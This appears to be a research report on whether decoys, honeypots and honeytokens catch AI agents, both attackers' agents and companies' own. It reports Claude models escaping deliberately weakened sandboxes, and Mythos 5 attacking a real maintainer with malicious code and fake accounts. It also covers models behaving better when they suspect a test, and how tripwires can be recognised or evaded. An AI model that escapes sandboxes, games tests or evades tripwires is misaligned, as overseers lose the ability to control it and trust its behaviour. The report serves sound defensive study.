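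The agents still use some stealth. At a pharmaceutical company, the operator in CrowdStrike's case told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. So a noisy attacker can still try to avoid monitored machines. If anything, this should help decoys, because a decoy machine can raise an alarm without any visible security software on it, and would therefore look like a good target to agents with those instructions.

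### Whether a decoy caught any of them

Ordinary security tools caught the campaign that McCarthy and Ramati describe in most detail. General detection rules flagged the activity, and a monitoring program detected the attacker's behaviour inside the victim's systems. The FBI also mentions that security software blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a company's accounts. When McCarthy and Ramati write that agents "create canary accounts", they mean accounts the agents set up for themselves, not decoys.

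The lack of a reported catch is weak evidence against decoys, because the victims may not have had any and companies often don't publish what first alerted them. Still, no public report of a real AI-driven intrusion confirms the near-perfect hit rates from laboratory tests.

Decoys have exposed real thefts, but nobody has shown that AI committed them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI services. Dragos says attackers then used some of those secrets. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so Dragos could trace the thefts to three providers. Another security company, Sekoia, ran a decoy server for building AI applications, and an intruder stole credentials from it and tried to misuse its AI agent. That agent was part of the bait, and the intruder may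 have been a person.

### What honeypots on the internet recorded

Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, made an early attempt to count AI attackers. In 2024 and 2025, it put honeypots on the internet that accepted remote logins. They contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a simple script would ignore. The researchers also timed each visitor's replies, since a model tends to take longer than a script but less time than a person.

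They recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents, or about one agent per million attempts. AI agents probably made up a larger share of attackers than of attempts, because a single script can make thousands of attempts. The count could be too high, because some of the eight may not have been AI, or too low, because an agent that ignored the hidden instructions could have gone uncounted. It also predates ARTEX by more than a year, so it is weak evidence of how common such agents are now.

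*Say Shibboleth* (November 2026) addresses the later problem of identifying the model behind an attack. Its authors, one of whom also worked on the Palisade honeypots, built fake services that offer something an attacker wants, such as access keys. To get it, the agent has to state which model it is running on and write a short text, such as a record of the change it wants to make. If the agent doesn't give a usable name, a classifier compares its writing with samples from known models.

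With 15 candidate models, the method picked the right one about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for a random guess. In a separate test, it identified which of four agent programs was running the model 92% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names they gave became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them. But the classifier always chooses the closest known model, so it would give a wrong answer for any model outside the 15.

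Knowing which model an attacker uses matters because laboratory results differ so much between models. The FBI reports that the attackers' ARTEX systems that researchers have examined mostly run cheap models from the DeepSeek Flash family. In tests by Roh and colleagues, a small DeepSeek model was easier to fool than Claude Opus 4.8. Even if decoys were catching most ARTEX attacks today, that would be weak evidence that they would catch attackers using the best models.

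Some attackers seem to have better models. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which AI agents used more than 50 known attack techniques and did work that would normally take people about two weeks. The attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used frontier models, but had reason to exaggerate.

### A script that took every key

A series of thefts in late August and early September 2026 is an example of a completely undiscriminating search. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small group of honeypots that offered files of fake AWS credentials. Over six days, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 sets of credentials (the post also gives the number as 52).

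On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 different sets of credentials from one fake workstation. Within ten seconds it was using stolen credentials to call Amazon's cheapest AI model, and Amazon refused all 19 calls. The thief went through a long list of places where credential files are often found, took whatever was there and tried it, whereas a person might have wondered why one workstation held so many sets.

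hrbrmstr attributes the thefts to a script and can't tell whether one person or several ran it. The requests pretended to come from well-known AI companies' web crawlers, including one called GrokBot, but that was a disguise and is not evidence that an AI chose the targets. The case therefore supports the simple probability argument, but only for an attacker that recognises nothing. It can't show how an agent that reads a file and thinks about it would behave.

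The theft does show that use triggers can work very quickly against an attacker in a hurry. The thief tested the keys almost immediately, probably to see whether they were worth keeping, so the delay between theft and alarm depended mostly on how fast the alert travelled.

### Why honeypot records can't give a hit rate

A honeypot records only those who touch it, so its records can't show how many others came across it and left it alone. Suppose one records 500 AI agents in a month. Its hit rate would be 50% if 1,000 agents came across it and 5% if 10,000 did.

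One of the six machines in the September thefts used a stolen canary credential but never appeared in the honeypots' own logs, so hrbrmstr knew about it only because the credential had a separate alarm. If that thief had taken the credential and decided not to use it, neither the logs nor the alarm would have shown the theft.

A rising count of agents caught by honeypots doesn't show that honeypots are becoming more reliable, because the number of attackers may be rising faster. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November. Fewer than ten new ones appeared each week in August, and at least 900 each week after the author withdrew the code. If attacks had grown a hundredfold over that time while the share that touched a honeypot fell from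 80% to 8%, honeypots would still have recorded ten times as many agents.

The number of control panels gives only a rough idea of how many attackers there are, and honeypots record only some of those attackers. Many panels belong to researchers and professional testers, a panel that moves to a new address counts twice, and panels behind a firewall don't appear in the count. Attackers can also use a single panel against hundreds of organisations, as CrowdStrike's case shows.

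Honeypot records also overrepresent attackers who search widely, because those attackers are more likely to come across a honeypot. Suppose one of a million internet addresses is a honeypot. Ten attackers scan all million addresses, and 1,000 others each attack one address picked at random. The honeypot will record all ten scanners, but has only about a one in a thousand chance of recording even one of the others. Anyone who studied its records would conclude that every attacker scans all the addresses, when 99% of them tried only one.

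Real targeted attackers are even less likely to appear, because they choose a company that has something they want, and a honeypot on the open internet usually isn't part of such a company. Decoys inside a company's network have a milder form of the same problem. They would have no record of an intruder who went straight to one database and left, just as the decoys in Ghifiardi's first study had no record of the small model.

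### What incident investigations could add

Investigators could estimate the hit rate much more accurately by starting from intrusions discovered in other ways, such as through a ransom demand or an alert from ordinary security software. They would check which victims had decoys and whether the intruder touched any. The hit rate would be the share of intrusions on those victims in which a decoy fired, with the total including intruders who touched no decoys.

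The result would probably still be too high, because intruders who trip ordinary alarms are likely to trip decoys as well. Suppose that 80 of 100 intrusions are noisy and 20 are quiet, and that decoys fire in 90% of the noisy ones and 30% of the quiet ones. The true hit rate is 78%. If other alarms reveal 60 of the noisy intrusions but only two of the quiet ones, decoys will have fired in about 88% of the intrusions investigators know about. Intrusions discovered through the harm they did, such as a ransom demand or stolen data for sale, would be a fairer sample than those discovered through an alarm.

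Investigators would need to record which decoys the intruder could have reached, which ones it listed, opened or used, how many real resources it opened, and when the first alarm and the first harmful action happened, as well as whether an alarm went off. The times would give the lead time, and the number of real resources opened would make it possible to compare wide and narrow searches. Published accounts of ARTEX mostly give totals such as commands per hour, which aren't enough to calculate the lead time or make that comparison.

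If an agent doesn't touch a decoy, the victim can't tell from its logs whether the agent recognised the decoy or never came across it, but the agent's written reasoning in the attacker's records might show which. The operator in CrowdStrike's case occasionally left agent transcripts exposed on the internet, and McCarthy and Ramati had one operator's leaked logs, which let them see both sides of an attack.

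These transcripts come from operators careless enough to leave them exposed, who may also be less likely to tell their agents about decoys. But even a few dozen transcripts of attacks on companies that had decoys could show whether agents ever suspect a decoy and, if so, whether they leave it alone.

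## Tests of organisations' own agents

A company can log everything its own agents do, including the runs in which they touch no decoy. Anthropic has published the largest tests of this kind. In them, recent Claude models often reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes, and honeytokens would have interrupted most of the escapes that Anthropic replayed. False alarms are a bigger problem with a company's own agents than with attackers, because nearly everything those agents do is permitted.

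### How permitted agents stray

A company's own agent has a task, valid credentials and often a description of the system, so it needs to search less than an outsider's agent, which usually has to work out where things are. When a company's agent goes somewhere it shouldn't, it is often trying to finish the job. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox for this reason. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including some that no written rule forbids.

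The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes similar behaviour in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the sandboxes it uses to train agents. Its agents searched the platform's files for leftover answers and looked outside the sandbox for existing solutions. Work produced this way can look correct, so DeepSeek warns that checking the final output is not enough. A decoy answer in one of those places could show that an agent had looked there.

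Agents can also stray outside a test without anyone noticing for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had not covered it. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

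An alarm on any connection leaving the test environment could have exposed these cases immediately. Decoys inside the environment would have helped much less, because Claude's task was to attack what it found there.

OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 involved about 17,600 automated actions over four and a half days, according to Gans. An agent that active has many chances to touch a decoy, although this one was not Hugging Face's own.

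The blog post *Honeypots for AI Agents* suggests treating it as a sign of straying when an agent uses resources nobody explicitly directed it to use. This works well for a narrow task such as repairing one database, but badly for finding out why a website is slow, because nobody can list in advance every file the agent may need.

### Siren's weakened sandboxes

O'Rahilly and Kaviani built Siren to measure how often models leave a sandbox and what they do next. It has 26 sandbox environments, each with a deliberate weakness such as a misconfiguration or a publicly known vulnerability. Combining these environments with different tasks and prompts gives more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, which all run inside a second, much stronger sandbox with no internet access.

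*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) is the fullest account from outside Anthropic of the results. In the test, an item that would help with the task sits just outside the sandbox. It may be a file, a credential or an imitation internet service. The prompt never gives permission to leave. Many scenarios add a "tempter", such as a deadline, a warning about the cost of failure or an instruction to search thoroughly.

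Six Claude models took the test without the released products' safeguards. The four newest, Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Siren separately counts "misaligned use", meaning use of outside material that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Those four models did this in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

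Each of the newest models reached outside the sandbox at least 13 times for every case of misaligned use. For Mythos 5 the ratio was below four to one, since it misused outside material in more than a quarter of all scenarios. An alarm that fires whenever an agent reaches outside is therefore much weaker evidence of misuse with the newest models than with Mythos 5, though it is still good evidence that the sandbox has a hole. A company that mainly wants to stop misuse could rely more on alarms that fire when an agent uses outside material, but it would get its warning later.

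Anthropic also changed the prompts and tools to see what affected the rate of reaching outside.

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Removing deadlines and cost warnings | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
| Removing text that gave broad authority or asked for a thorough search | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of six models |
| Naming the sandbox type and listing six rules | Fell by 68% to 96% |
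| Adding a tool for reporting problems | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Rules, reporting tool and a check on each action | Fell to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

The second row is the most relevant to search breadth. A drop of 23 points or more is very large when the newest models' overall rates were only 21% to 32%. It suggests that agents told to look everywhere, or given free use of their machine, are much more likely to cross a boundary and so meet a tripwire beyond it. But the figure covers both kinds of text, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from less searching. It also counts only whether an agent reached outside, so opening one outside file counts the same as opening fifty.

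Anthropic has not fully worked out why misuse is less common in the newer models. Its researchers think training examples and exercises about respecting boundaries may have helped, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

Evaluation awareness is another possible reason. Anthropic cautions that the newer models may be more careful in Siren because they suspect a test, according to the blogger claudenews (2026) in *When an agent can escape*. If so, they might misuse more outside material in real work than they do in Siren.

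Anthropic's other tests give a rough idea of how much this could explain. In automated audits of general behaviour, a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the safety report on Mythos 5.2.

If those shares also applied in Siren, and models never misused outside material when they suspected a test, all of Mythos 5.1's misuse would have come from the other 65% of its runs, at a rate of about 20%. At the same rate in runs where it didn't suspect a test, Mythos 5.2 would have misused outside material in about 11% of all scenarios, but it did so in at most 1.6%. An increase in test awareness of this size would therefore explain only a small part of the improvement.

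The calculation is invalid if Siren looks much more like a test than the audits do. That is quite possible, since a useful credential just outside a broken sandbox is suspiciously convenient. cheema also argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) found that all six models studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Siren's rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in ordinary work, and Anthropic says they do not predict how often escapes happen in practice.

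### Replaying the escapes with honeytokens

In December 2026, Anthropic proposed using honeytokens to detect and stop agents that leave their sandboxes or exceed their scope. A company puts random strings in places where its agents should never go, such as a directory outside the sandbox's shared files. A prompt filter then blocks any request that would bring one of these strings into the model's context (the text it receives).

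Anthropic's researchers tested honeytokens by replaying 1,753 recorded Siren sessions. An alarm outside the inner sandbox had recorded an escape in 1,294 of them. Pogorelec reports that honeytokens would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those 1,294 sessions, or 93.4%. In all but 11 of the 1,209, the block came before the model had seen the secret. Excluding those 11 lowers the rate to 92.6%.

The agents escaped in 1,294 of these sessions, or 74%, which is more than twice the highest rate for the newest models in Siren's main results. The sessions may have come from an older model or a more tempting set-up. The 93% might not hold for a model that leaves its sandbox less often and perhaps more carefully.

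The 85 missed escapes might also matter more than the 93% average suggests. Each environment had about 50 escapes on average, so two environments with badly placed tokens could account for nearly all the misses. A company whose sandbox resembled one of those two would then have had almost no protection, while most others would have been almost completely protected.

The main weakness of the replay is that the agents' actions were already fixed. A replay can show whether a honeytoken lay in an agent's path, but not which path the agent would have taken if it had expected honeytokens, or what it would have done after the block.

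Telling an agent that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line did not mention honeytokens. But if newer models respond more to what they expect, recordings of agents that did not expect tripwires will be a less reliable guide to the behaviour of agents that do.

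If agents expect honeytokens, the company could be safer even though the honeytokens look less reliable. Suppose the expectation had prevented 1,000 of the 1,209 escapes that honeytokens would have interrupted, and none of the 85 that they missed. Escapes would have fallen from 1,294 to 294, but the hit rate would have fallen from 93% to 71%. Agents could instead avoid the tokens and still leave the sandbox just as often. A live test would have to count escapes as well as alarms to distinguish these outcomes.

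The 93% also doesn't measure false alarms, because it comes only from sessions with an escape. The 459 sessions without a recorded escape would be better for finding false alarms, and sessions of ordinary work would be better still.

### When permitted work sets off an alarm

In Study 4 of *Optional Traps*, a legitimate agent set off a tripwire. Ghifiardi ran four trials in which several attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the same mock service. In one trial, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but opened the debug page anyway, found a fake key there and used it instead of its own. The service cut off the legitimate agent and four attackers, so one in five of its cutoffs in that trial was wrong.

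In another trial, with a different small model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. A third trial ended when the agents ran out of time, and the fourth used a fixed script instead of a model. The study therefore shows that this kind of alarm can happen, but not how often it would with the larger models companies use.

Whether the alarm was false is also debatable. The agent had a permitted task, but nobody had given it that key. Ghifiardi calls the case a false positive, which is reasonable if the aim is to catch intruders. A company that wants to know when its agents use credentials they were not given would count it as a success. Either way, the company should not respond as it would to an intruder.

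False alarms like these add up quickly in a large company. Suppose its agents carry out 10,000 permitted tasks a day and each task has a 0.1% chance of touching a decoy by accident. That produces about 10 false alarms a day, or about 100 if wider search raises the chance tenfold. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the daily work grows from under two hours to almost 17.

The benefit of wider search is much smaller if the tripwires already catch most misconduct. Suppose one task a day goes seriously wrong at a company, and the tripwires catch 93% of these cases. Even if wider search raised that to 100%, the company would catch only one extra case about every two weeks. It would also get about 90 more false alarms a day, or roughly 1,300 for each extra case caught. The share of alarms that were real would fall from about one in 12 to about one in 100.

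With a company's own agents, a tripwire can become more likely to fire but less informative. This problem doesn't arise with an outside attacker's agent.

The 0.1% false alarm rate is an average, and the false alarms may all come from a few tasks. If ten of the 10,000 tasks are inventories in which the agent always opens a decoy, and it never opens one in the other tasks, the company can expect those ten alarms. But if it ignores them automatically, it will miss an agent that misbehaves while making an inventory.

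Chance matches are a much smaller problem. Anthropic recommends random strings of at least eight characters. Eight case-sensitive letters and digits can form about 218 trillion strings, so a company sending ten gigabytes of prompts a day would see a particular token by chance about once in 60 years. Nearly all false alarms will come from tokens placed where agents have reason to read.

### Narrower permissions and reversible responses

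Organisations can reduce stray touches most directly by giving each agent access only to what its task needs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies check whether the company has deliberately fitted permissions to tasks, and whether agents can obtain credentials or data that their tasks don't require.

In the account with 360 resources, an agent that repairs one database might need only 20. If it has access to only those 20, and all six decoys are among the other 340, it can't open a decoy while doing permitted work. An alarm then means that the agent found a way past its permissions or that somebody set them wrongly, and the company would want to know about either. Read-only access limits the damage an agent can do, but it helps less with false alarms because an agent that may read everything can still open every decoy.

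Narrow permissions prevent some useful tasks that need broad access, such as making an inventory of an account. They also don't stop an agent from misusing the 20 resources it is allowed to open, and decoys elsewhere won't detect that misuse.

Clear instructions can help where permissions have to stay broad. One of the six rules Anthropic tested in Siren is that the agent should stop and say so when it needs something it was not given. If the rules reduced stray touches in ordinary work by the same proportion as in Siren, the 100 false alarms a day would fall to between 4 and 32. That is a big assumption, because Siren's scenarios tempt the agent to stray. But any remaining alarms should also be more informative, because the agent will have crossed a boundary that its instructions spelled out.

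With the reporting tool, the agent can report a weakness instead of exploiting it or abandoning the task. Each accurate report also alerts the company to a weakness in its sandbox before an agent has exploited it.

The company can also reduce the disruption from each false alarm. Ghifiardi advises treating the use of bait as "high-signal but not conclusive" and recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse. In Study 4, the service cut off only the agent that had used the fake key, and only for 15 minutes. With 100 false alarms a day, such pauses would take up 25 hours of agents' time. If each agent instead had to wait four hours for a person to clear it, the total would be 400 hours.

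A 15-minute pause still interrupts a real attacker. In one trial, the service cut off three attacking agents within a minute of showing them the bait and refused 58 of their later requests, while the other agents kept their access. But an attacker can come back when the pause ends, so somebody has to check the alarm before then, or the service has to extend the pause automatically if the attacker touches the bait again.

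Anthropic's filter can block agents other than the one that read the honeytoken. When a helper agent reads a honeytoken, the error message contains the token by default. If the main agent includes that message in its next prompt, the filter blocks the main agent too. This is sensible during a real escape, but one accidental read can also halt a whole team of agents. An outsider who learns a token could cause similar disruption by getting it into the company's prompts, although the company can replace the exposed token to restore service.

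## Research on whether models notice that they are being tested

Nearly every hit rate so far comes from a test, so it applies to real work only if agents behave the same way in both. Newer models are generally better at recognising tests. Models often behave better when they recognise a test, but they may also behave worse if they decide that nothing around them is real.

### Asking, reading, probing and steering

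The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked leading models whether each came from a test or real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the human baseline as 0.819.

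A high score shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but an agent busy with a task may never consider whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, and Li and colleagues say nobody has tested that assumption.

A model may also be recognising the format of a test prompt rather than its purpose. Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently. One Llama model's score fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

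Researchers can instead read the reasoning a model writes as it works. This reveals suspicions that researchers didn't ask about, but misses any the model doesn't write down. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed being tested in up to a third of some runs. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time, though their behavior didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware.

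A probe looks for awareness in the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models, and each could tell test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 at its best layer. But the probes' results barely correlated with what the models wrote, and for four of the six the correlation was no stronger than for a probe pointing in a random direction. Finding the information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Outsiders can't probe a model at all if its developer keeps its internals private.

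In steering, researchers strengthen or suppress the internal pattern associated with test awareness and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Unlike the other methods, this can show that awareness causes a behaviour. However, strong steering can damage the model's reasoning in general, and the pattern may also represent something besides awareness.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Similarly, many models called decoys suspicious but attacked them anyway.

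### Whether stronger models notice more

Li and colleagues asked 12 models about 746 transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three closed families the newest model scored highest. Google's models improved from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's improved from 0.76 to 0.89, but the older model was the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer one was the large Opus 4.6, so size may account for some of the gain.

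Among open models, size matters less than training. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models and found that a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the score. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17, and letting it reason before answering made no reliable difference. Heidari and colleagues followed two open models through their training and found that the internal distinction between tests and real use existed before instruction training, and that instruction training made it clearer.

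*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports a 2025 claim that awareness grows with model size according to a power law. The 2025 work probed the models' internal activity, while Nayan and colleagues asked the models, so both findings may be correct. A larger model could have a clearer internal signal without giving much better answers.

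Even with the best of these scores, an agent careful not to mistake real work for a test would miss many tests. If a model's ratings of tests and of real work follow two bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.89 would let it flag only about 37% of tests while wrongly flagging no more than 2% of real work. A score of 0.95 would let it flag about 61%.

### When awareness changes conduct

The best-known evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with the model. Anthropic tested the model in 100 honeypot scenarios, such as one in which it could delete files that showed its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios and remarked in more than 80% of them that it might be in a test.

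The researchers then suppressed internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested, one at a time. The model mentioned tests less often, and suppressing some patterns made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios. For most patterns, the rate was 1–5% or zero. Suppressing ten random patterns just as strongly produced no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The 8–9% figure is the highest of several results, so it probably overstates the effect of any single pattern.

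The effect also depended on the scenario. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50 in a test of whether it would sabotage research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a test involving financial crimes. Even with this awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less in the honeypot scenarios than the older Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them.

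Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested. It adds that this need not involve scheming, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research tested the model independently and could not rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

Results from other models are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research in which steering models' awareness of being tested changed safety-related behaviour in different directions in different models. It also cites a study in which adding or removing remarks about tests in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

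Nayan and colleagues sent differently framed harmful requests to 35 open models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response cut compliance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and telling them that the situation was real cut it by 5.8. Expecting a test therefore probably doesn't explain the better behavior by itself, since telling models that the situation was real worked at least as well. Calling the situation hypothetical made some models more compliant, one of them by 30 points.

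A model has a reason to be careful if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but if it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may see no harm in doing anything it likes.

### The UK institute's replays

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave several models a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

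Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. During a long task, the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, inserted as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, and let the model continue in a simulation.

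When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually said with about four additions that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But even with all 16, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. If those runs are a random sample, the true rate is probably at least 86%. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, reducing the number of such runs to 3 of 25.

The belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore looks more like an excuse for carrying on than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. The replays really were simulated, which weakens this evidence. The model may have noticed, and that would have given it some reason to doubt the summary's claims about a real person.

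The institute also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for later Anthropic models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

But the later models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The newer models are probably both somewhat better behaved and somewhat better at noticing when their behavior is being tested.

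OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were made up, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have attacked less often if it had believed the targets were real.

This kind of awareness would also distort a hit rate, which counts only runs with misconduct. Opus 5.5 never delivered an attack in 300 runs, so it would provide no deliveries for testing a tripwire. If a model misbehaves only when it fails to notice the test, the hit rate counts only the runs in which it was least observant. The model may also be worse than usual at noticing decoys in those runs, which would make the measured hit rate too high.

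### Whether a wide search supplies the clues

An agent that searches more widely has more chances to find a sign that it is being tested. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* reports two runs in which the model worked out that it was probably being tested, identified the benchmark and obtained the answers. Anthropic expects this to become more feasible as models get better at long searches and other skills.

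The first clue seems to have come from the question itself rather than from the search. According to the newsletter Natural 20, the model looked at the question again after hundreds of failed attempts and decided that it seemed artificial. The long search mattered because it kept failing, and because more searching let the model confirm its guess. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one run used about 40.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 38 times the median.

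That post also says that "unconventional problem-solving" was 3.7 times as common when several agents worked together (0.87%) as when one worked alone (0.24%). These rates match the counts of unintended solutions in Anthropic's corrected system card for the model, which lists 11 with several agents and three with one. They don't measure whether the agents noticed they were being tested. Most of the 11 came from answers that had leaked onto the public web, which an agent can find without suspecting a test. With so few cases, the difference could also be chance.

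Searching more can also turn up false clues. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, though many real projects contain one. It also treated ordinary network records and low download counts as suspicious. In the replays with all 16 additions, it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

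There is little direct evidence that searching more widely makes models better at recognising tests. The BrowseComp cases show that it can, but the replays show that a longer run can also make a model more confident of something false. An experiment would need to vary how much the same model can explore, in both real and artificial settings, and measure how often its suspicions of being tested are right.

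### A fake scenario and a single decoy

In one important way, it is easier for an agent to notice that a whole scenario is artificial than to spot a decoy in a real system, because any part of the scenario can reveal that the rest is fake. Suppose each item an agent opens in an artificial account has an independent 1% chance of revealing the pretence. The agent would find out within 20 items in 18% of runs and within 150 items in 78%.

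In the real account, which has six decoys among 360 resources, an agent that opens 150 resources at random will open two or three decoys on average. The other resources don't reveal that these are fake, although the agent can compare the decoys with them. An agent can also recognise that a scenario is artificial after opening a hundred files, but that would be too late to avoid a tripwire triggered by reading a file.

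Recognising a test also has different consequences from recognising a decoy. An agent may change its behaviour for the rest of the run once it recognises a test. If it recognises one decoy in a real account, it knows that somebody is watching for intruders, but it still has to find the real data and could still touch the other five decoys.

A high score for evaluation awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model can avoid tripwires in real work. It is much stronger evidence that tripwire tests may produce misleading results, because these tests usually take place in artificial accounts.

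### When a trap is informative

AI control is the study of how to use AI models safely even if they may be working against the people who run them. Researchers in the field argue that a trap is informative only if the agent can't tell it from a real opportunity, because a dishonest agent that recognises the trap will leave it alone, just as an honest one would.

Anthropic reasoned in much the same way about Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that the blogger Willison quotes, the company says it declined to publish full results from three families of scenarios because the model often wrote that it was in a test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another leading model's alignment for the same reason.

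If a model recognises a trap, its good behaviour there is uninformative, but bad behaviour is still evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated, because models sometimes say this about real situations. They cite OpenAI's finding that in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation. A model that attacks whenever it believes this could therefore attack during real work.

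Realistic traps seem possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. But models change quickly, so a newer model may reliably recognize a trap that earlier ones could not.

### What a silent tripwire proves

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent misbehaved during a run, and then learns that no tripwire fired. How much should this reassure the company?

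The calculation is easiest with odds (a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9). Suppose a misbehaving agent trips an alarm with probability h and a well-behaved one never does. If no alarm goes off, the odds of misbehaviour are multiplied by 1 − h. The table uses the earlier hit rates for an account in which one resource in 60 is a decoy.

| Search | Chance that a misbehaving agent trips an alarm | Silence multiplies the odds by | A 10% suspicion becomes |
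|---|---|---|---|
| 20 looks, recognises no decoys | 29% | 0.71 | 7% |
| 150 looks, recognises no decoys | 92% | 0.08 | 0.9% |
| 20 looks, recognises 90% | 3% | 0.97 | 10% |
| 150 looks, recognises 90% | 22% | 0.78 | 8% |

If two agents are equally good at recognising decoys and neither triggers a tripwire, the one that searched more widely has given better evidence of good behaviour. But an agent that recognises 90% of decoys can search very widely without triggering a tripwire and still leave the company almost as suspicious as before.

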